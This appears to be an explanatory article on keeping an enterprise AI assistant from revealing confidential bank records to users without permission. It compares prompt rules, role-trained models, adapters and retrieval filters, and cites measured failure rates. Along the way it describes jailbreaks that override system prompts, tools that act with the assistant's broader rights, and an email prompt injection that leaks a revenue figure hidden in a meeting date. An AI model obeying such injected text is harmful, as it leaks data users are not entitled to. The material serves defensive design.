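Account limits control how many answers a person gets, but not what those answers contain. Suppose the bank now lets its 40 tellers and two auditors query the same assistant. The auditors may read fraud investigation files but the tellers may not, so a teller who asks why a customer's transfer is late should not learn that the customer is under investigation.

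Permission to query a model is therefore different from permission to learn everything it knows or can look up. The bank could try to control what each user learns in four ways:

| Design | What makes the decision | What can override it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role stated in the prompt | The model, as it writes each answer | Persuasive wording, or the model's own mistakes | Little to set up, but less reliable as the rules grow longer |
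| Model trained to respond to roles | The model's weights | The same, though less often in tests | Training examples for each role, and retraining when the rules change |
| Separate models or adapters | The software that picks a model for each user | A wrong role, or a record in the wrong training set | Extra training and storage |
| Documents filtered before retrieval | The search software | Wrong or outdated permissions, or tools with broader rights | Keeping every document's permissions current |

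### Stating the role in the prompt

The simplest design is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "The user is a teller and must not receive information from investigation files."

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a test of role-based rules in hiring, with 56 CVs and four language models that assess applicants. An unauthorised user asked the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When nothing in the prompt showed where a request came from, the models complied 65% of the time. A rule about which roles could change the hiring policy cut compliance to 6%, and labelling the user's text as user input cut it further. A complete ban on changes also cut compliance to 6%, but the role rule still lets authorised users make changes.

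A failure rate of 6% is too high for confidential files. If each reworded request had an independent 6% chance of success, a teller who tried 20 times would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The underlying weakness is that the model receives the rule, the role and the question as one text. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) points out that a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model disregard its instructions, can overrule a system prompt. The bank's proxy should at least take the role from the login system, so that a teller cannot get the auditor role by claiming it.

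Databases allow a more exact test, because an ordinary program can work out which requests a role permits. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) used Spider and BIRD, two collections of plain-language questions about databases. They gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to access limited to a few harmless tables. The model had to write a database query if the role permitted it, and refuse otherwise. In a second version, one language model wrote the query and another, the verifier, checked it against the role's permissions.

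The error rates below follow from the precision and recall that Klisura and colleagues report for prompts without worked examples:

| System | Forbidden requests allowed, Spider | Forbidden requests allowed, BIRD | Refusals that were mistaken, Spider | Refusals that were mistaken, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 29% | 24% | 9% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a verifier | 14% | 5% | 11% | 23% |
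| Mistral-7B alone | 44% | 39% | 36% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with a verifier | 16% | 13% | 9% | 23% |

The verifier helped, but longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the F1 score for refusals with a GPT-4o-mini verifier fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. These models were small even in 2025, so the table can't be used to estimate how often current models would fail. Klisura and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4.1, a stronger model, struggled when several access rules interacted.

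The test also suggests a better design. Klisura and colleagues used a program to determine the correct decisions by comparing the tables and columns a query needed with those the role could see. A database can make the same comparison. The bank can let the model write the query but run it under the teller's own database account, so the database blocks anything she may not read, regardless of the model's decision.

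### Why a model cannot keep mixed records apart

A database can refuse a request because it stores each record separately, with permissions attached. Fine-tuning adjusts shared weights and attaches no permissions to what the model learns. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on lending rules and investigation files together, it has no separate part of the model to close to tellers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse.

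Telling a model to keep investigations secret only makes some answers less likely. The information is still in the weights, and a differently worded question may bring it out. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, add that information can leak without an attacker or an exact quotation. A teller could ask an ordinary question and get a paraphrase of a file she isn't allowed to open.

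Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft consider the usual remedies insufficient. A filter on the model's output can detect an account number, but not whether a sentence about a customer's habits came from a permitted or a forbidden file.

Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of each record. It guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one record makes any result at most e^ε times as likely, where the bank chooses ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. But if 30 files describe the same investigation, the factor for all of them together is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, which is too large to be a useful limit. A much smaller ε would restore some protection but make the model less useful.

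### Training the model to respond to roles

Training can make a model more consistent about roles than an instruction does. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, divided users into experts, who could get answers on restricted subjects, and everyone else. Their system works as follows:

1. Ordinary login software establishes which group the user belongs to.
2. A small language model rewrites the question, favouring one set of less common words for experts and another for everyone else. It subtracts 10 from the score of each word outside the group's vocabulary, which makes that word about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others.
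3. The main model, fine-tuned on such rewritten questions, answers restricted questions in the experts' wording and refuses them in the other.

The user never sees the rewritten question, and the system rewrites everything she types, so she cannot simply copy the experts' vocabulary.

Saha and colleagues trained the main model on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs. Medical and legal questions stood in for restricted subjects. The table shows the share of restricted questions that the model refused to answer for non-experts, in four test sets that were not part of the training:

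| Test set | GPT-4o, instruction only | GPT-4o, ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-4o, sudoLLM | GPT-4.1-mini, sudoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 69.6% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.8% |
| MMLU, medical | 63.6% | 18.4% | 100% | 56.6% |
| LegalBench | 46.8% | 36.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| MMLU, legal | 95.2% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 87.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced near-perfect refusals on questions like those in the training set, but often not on the new sets. A bank that tested such a model only on familiar questions would have badly overestimated how reliably it refuses. sudoLLM did much better with GPT-4o, though it also refused to answer experts on 15% of the LegalBench questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it still answered over a third of the restricted medical questions.

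Saha and colleagues also tried a jailbreak that supplied the opening words of a forbidden answer. With sudoLLM, it succeeded about 0.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% to 44% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-4o had only an instruction, it succeeded 7% to 21% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test covered two groups and public knowledge, not five roles and confidential records. Saha and colleagues present sudoLLM as an additional layer of security.

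Klisura and colleagues saw a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar material. After fine-tuning on Spider, Mistral-7B allowed 7% of forbidden requests on new Spider questions but 19% on BIRD, where 44% of its refusals were mistaken.

Other researchers have varied how the model learns the user's role. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to release restricted knowledge when an authorised user supplies a secret key. Anyone who stole the key could also get that knowledge. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares models that generate answers suited to a role with classifiers trained to judge access. *Permit* (2026) instead modifies the model's internal representations. None of these methods removes the investigation files from a model that has already learned them.

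### Separate models and adapters

The most direct solution is to give tellers a model that has never been trained on investigation files. No prompt can then make it repeat what those files contain.

Instead of training a complete model for each group of records, the bank can keep one public base model and train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each group. Jayaraman and colleagues use the term "security domain" for a group of records that require the same credentials. Software outside the model checks the user's credentials and activates only the adapters for her domains, so nothing she types can change which adapters are active.

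Jayaraman and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and an early Mistral 7B model. When one adapter was active, statistical tests could almost always identify which one, scoring between 0.93 and 1.00 on average, where 0.5 is guessing. This confirms that the adapters behave differently, but the absence of the records from the tellers' adapter is a stronger reason to trust the design.

Auditors need both lending rules and investigation files, but combining adapters proved harder than separating them. The researchers scored each model on how much better it answered questions from the user's own domains than from other domains. For Llama and a user with two domains of short factual questions, the score was 0.20 with both adapters active, 0.18 with the two merged, and 0.59 with a single adapter trained on both domains. The two-adapter scores were low mainly because the adapters interfered with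 each other and worsened answers to permitted questions, not because the model leaked restricted information.

Training an adapter for every combination of domains quickly takes a lot of compute, because five domains have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations and ten have 1,023. The bank needs adapters only for the combinations that some role has.

#### Choosing the training documents

Bhatt and colleagues' rule is that a user may have access to a shared fine-tuned model only if she may read every document used to fine-tune it. The bank can start with a group of users and select the documents that all of them may read, or start with the documents and find the users who may read all of them.

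If the bank has no preference, one approach is to find a large biclique, a set of people and a set of documents in which every person may read every document. Its size is the number of person-document pairs. Suppose all 42 users may read 1,000 lending documents and only the two auditors may read 500 investigation files. A model for everyone covers 42 × 1,000 = 42,000 pairs. A model for the auditors, trained on all 1,500 documents, covers 2 × 1,500 = 3,000. The shared model scores higher, even if the auditors' work is more valuable. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users or documents extra weight.

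Finding the largest biclique is computationally hard in general, so their practical method starts from existing access lists. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

When an employee changes roles, the change takes effect as soon as the software selects a different adapter. Restricting a document takes longer because the adapters trained on it still contain information from it until the bank withdraws or retrains them.

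### Filtering documents before retrieval

The bank can also leave confidential records out of training and let the assistant look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the search covers only documents that the teller is allowed to read, the investigation files never reach the model. This works only if the model has not learned those files through fine-tuning.

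The filter has to run before the model receives any text. If the software retrieved everything and told the model to ignore forbidden passages, the bank would again be relying on the model to follow an instruction.

Even a filter in the right place is only as accurate as the permissions it uses. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists change and can be wrong, and leave both problems to future work. If an auditor becomes a teller at 9 a.m. but the search index doesn't update its permissions until 2 a.m. the next day, she can retrieve investigation files for another 17 hours. The bank can close this gap by checking the original system's current permissions for each selected document, but this makes answers slower.

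Copies are harder to control. If an auditor pastes two paragraphs from an investigation into a note in a shared folder, the note normally gets the folder's permissions. The filter relies on those permissions, so it will show the note to a teller even though the content should be restricted. The assistant can also create such copies, for example by saving a summary for reuse, so saved summaries should inherit the restrictions of every document they draw on.

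#### Tools that act with the assistant's rights

An assistant may also use tools to look up or change information in other systems. If a tool connects through the assistant's own service account, the other system checks that account's permissions, not the teller's. If she asks about a transfer, the tool searches the investigation system, which returns the file because the assistant is allowed to read it. The request bypasses the document filter. Unit 42's agent on Vertex AI had the same kind of excess permissions.

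The remedy is to pass the user's identity along with each request, in a short-lived token that the user cannot edit. The other system should then apply both sets of permissions:

records available = records the user may read ∩ records the assistant may read

A teller does not get the assistant's broader access rights by using it, and an auditor cannot use the assistant to reach systems that the bank has closed to the assistant. Older systems that accept only one shared account need a program in front of them to check both the user's rights and the assistant's.

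#### Answers that other people will read

Checking only the requester's permissions is not enough when someone else receives the result. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack on an email assistant in which an outsider hides an instruction in a message. When the recipient asks for a draft reply, the assistant retrieves a confidential revenue figure that she is entitled to see and proposes a meeting on a date whose number matches it. The date looks ordinary, so she approves the reply and unknowingly sends the figure to the attacker.

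One proposed rule lets the assistant use a document only if everyone involved has permission to read it. If a bank's auditor writes to a teller, for example, the assistant leaves out investigation files unless the auditor explicitly agrees to their use. The assistant must name the file when it asks for consent, because the draft alone may look harmless. The rule makes some replies less informative, and if the recipient is outside the bank, the assistant may have to use a public model without the bank's fine-tuning.

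### Rules that depend on meaning

Some of the bank's rules cannot be written as document permissions. A teller may need to know that a transfer is on hold, but should not learn that the reason is a fraud investigation. Both facts may be in one customer file, so a label on the whole file either hides the hold from her or reveals the investigation. Several documents she is permitted to see might also reveal the investigation when read together, even though none of them mentions it.

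The best argument for letting a model make access decisions is that it can recognise when a sentence implies an investigation, even if the sentence contains no forbidden word. *LLMAC* (2026) argues that a language model could combine roles, attributes and other signals in one decision and explain the result. The explanation helps an auditor review the decision, but the model may still decide differently when a user rewords the request.

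Bhatt and colleagues would not accept such a judgement as the main barrier, because every probabilistic defence can fail. Their objection is convincing for the investigation files, which ordinary software can withhold completely. For the sentence in the customer file, the bank must either rely on an imperfect judgement or withhold the whole file.

The bank can rely less on judgements made during a conversation. When a file enters the collection, a model could mark sensitive passages, and a person could check the marks before the software splits the file into separately labelled parts. The model can also check each draft answer for implications that no label captures, but only after the search software has removed every document the teller may not read. If the model makes a mistake in this check, the teller might still infer that an investigation exists, but she could not see the investigation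 file.
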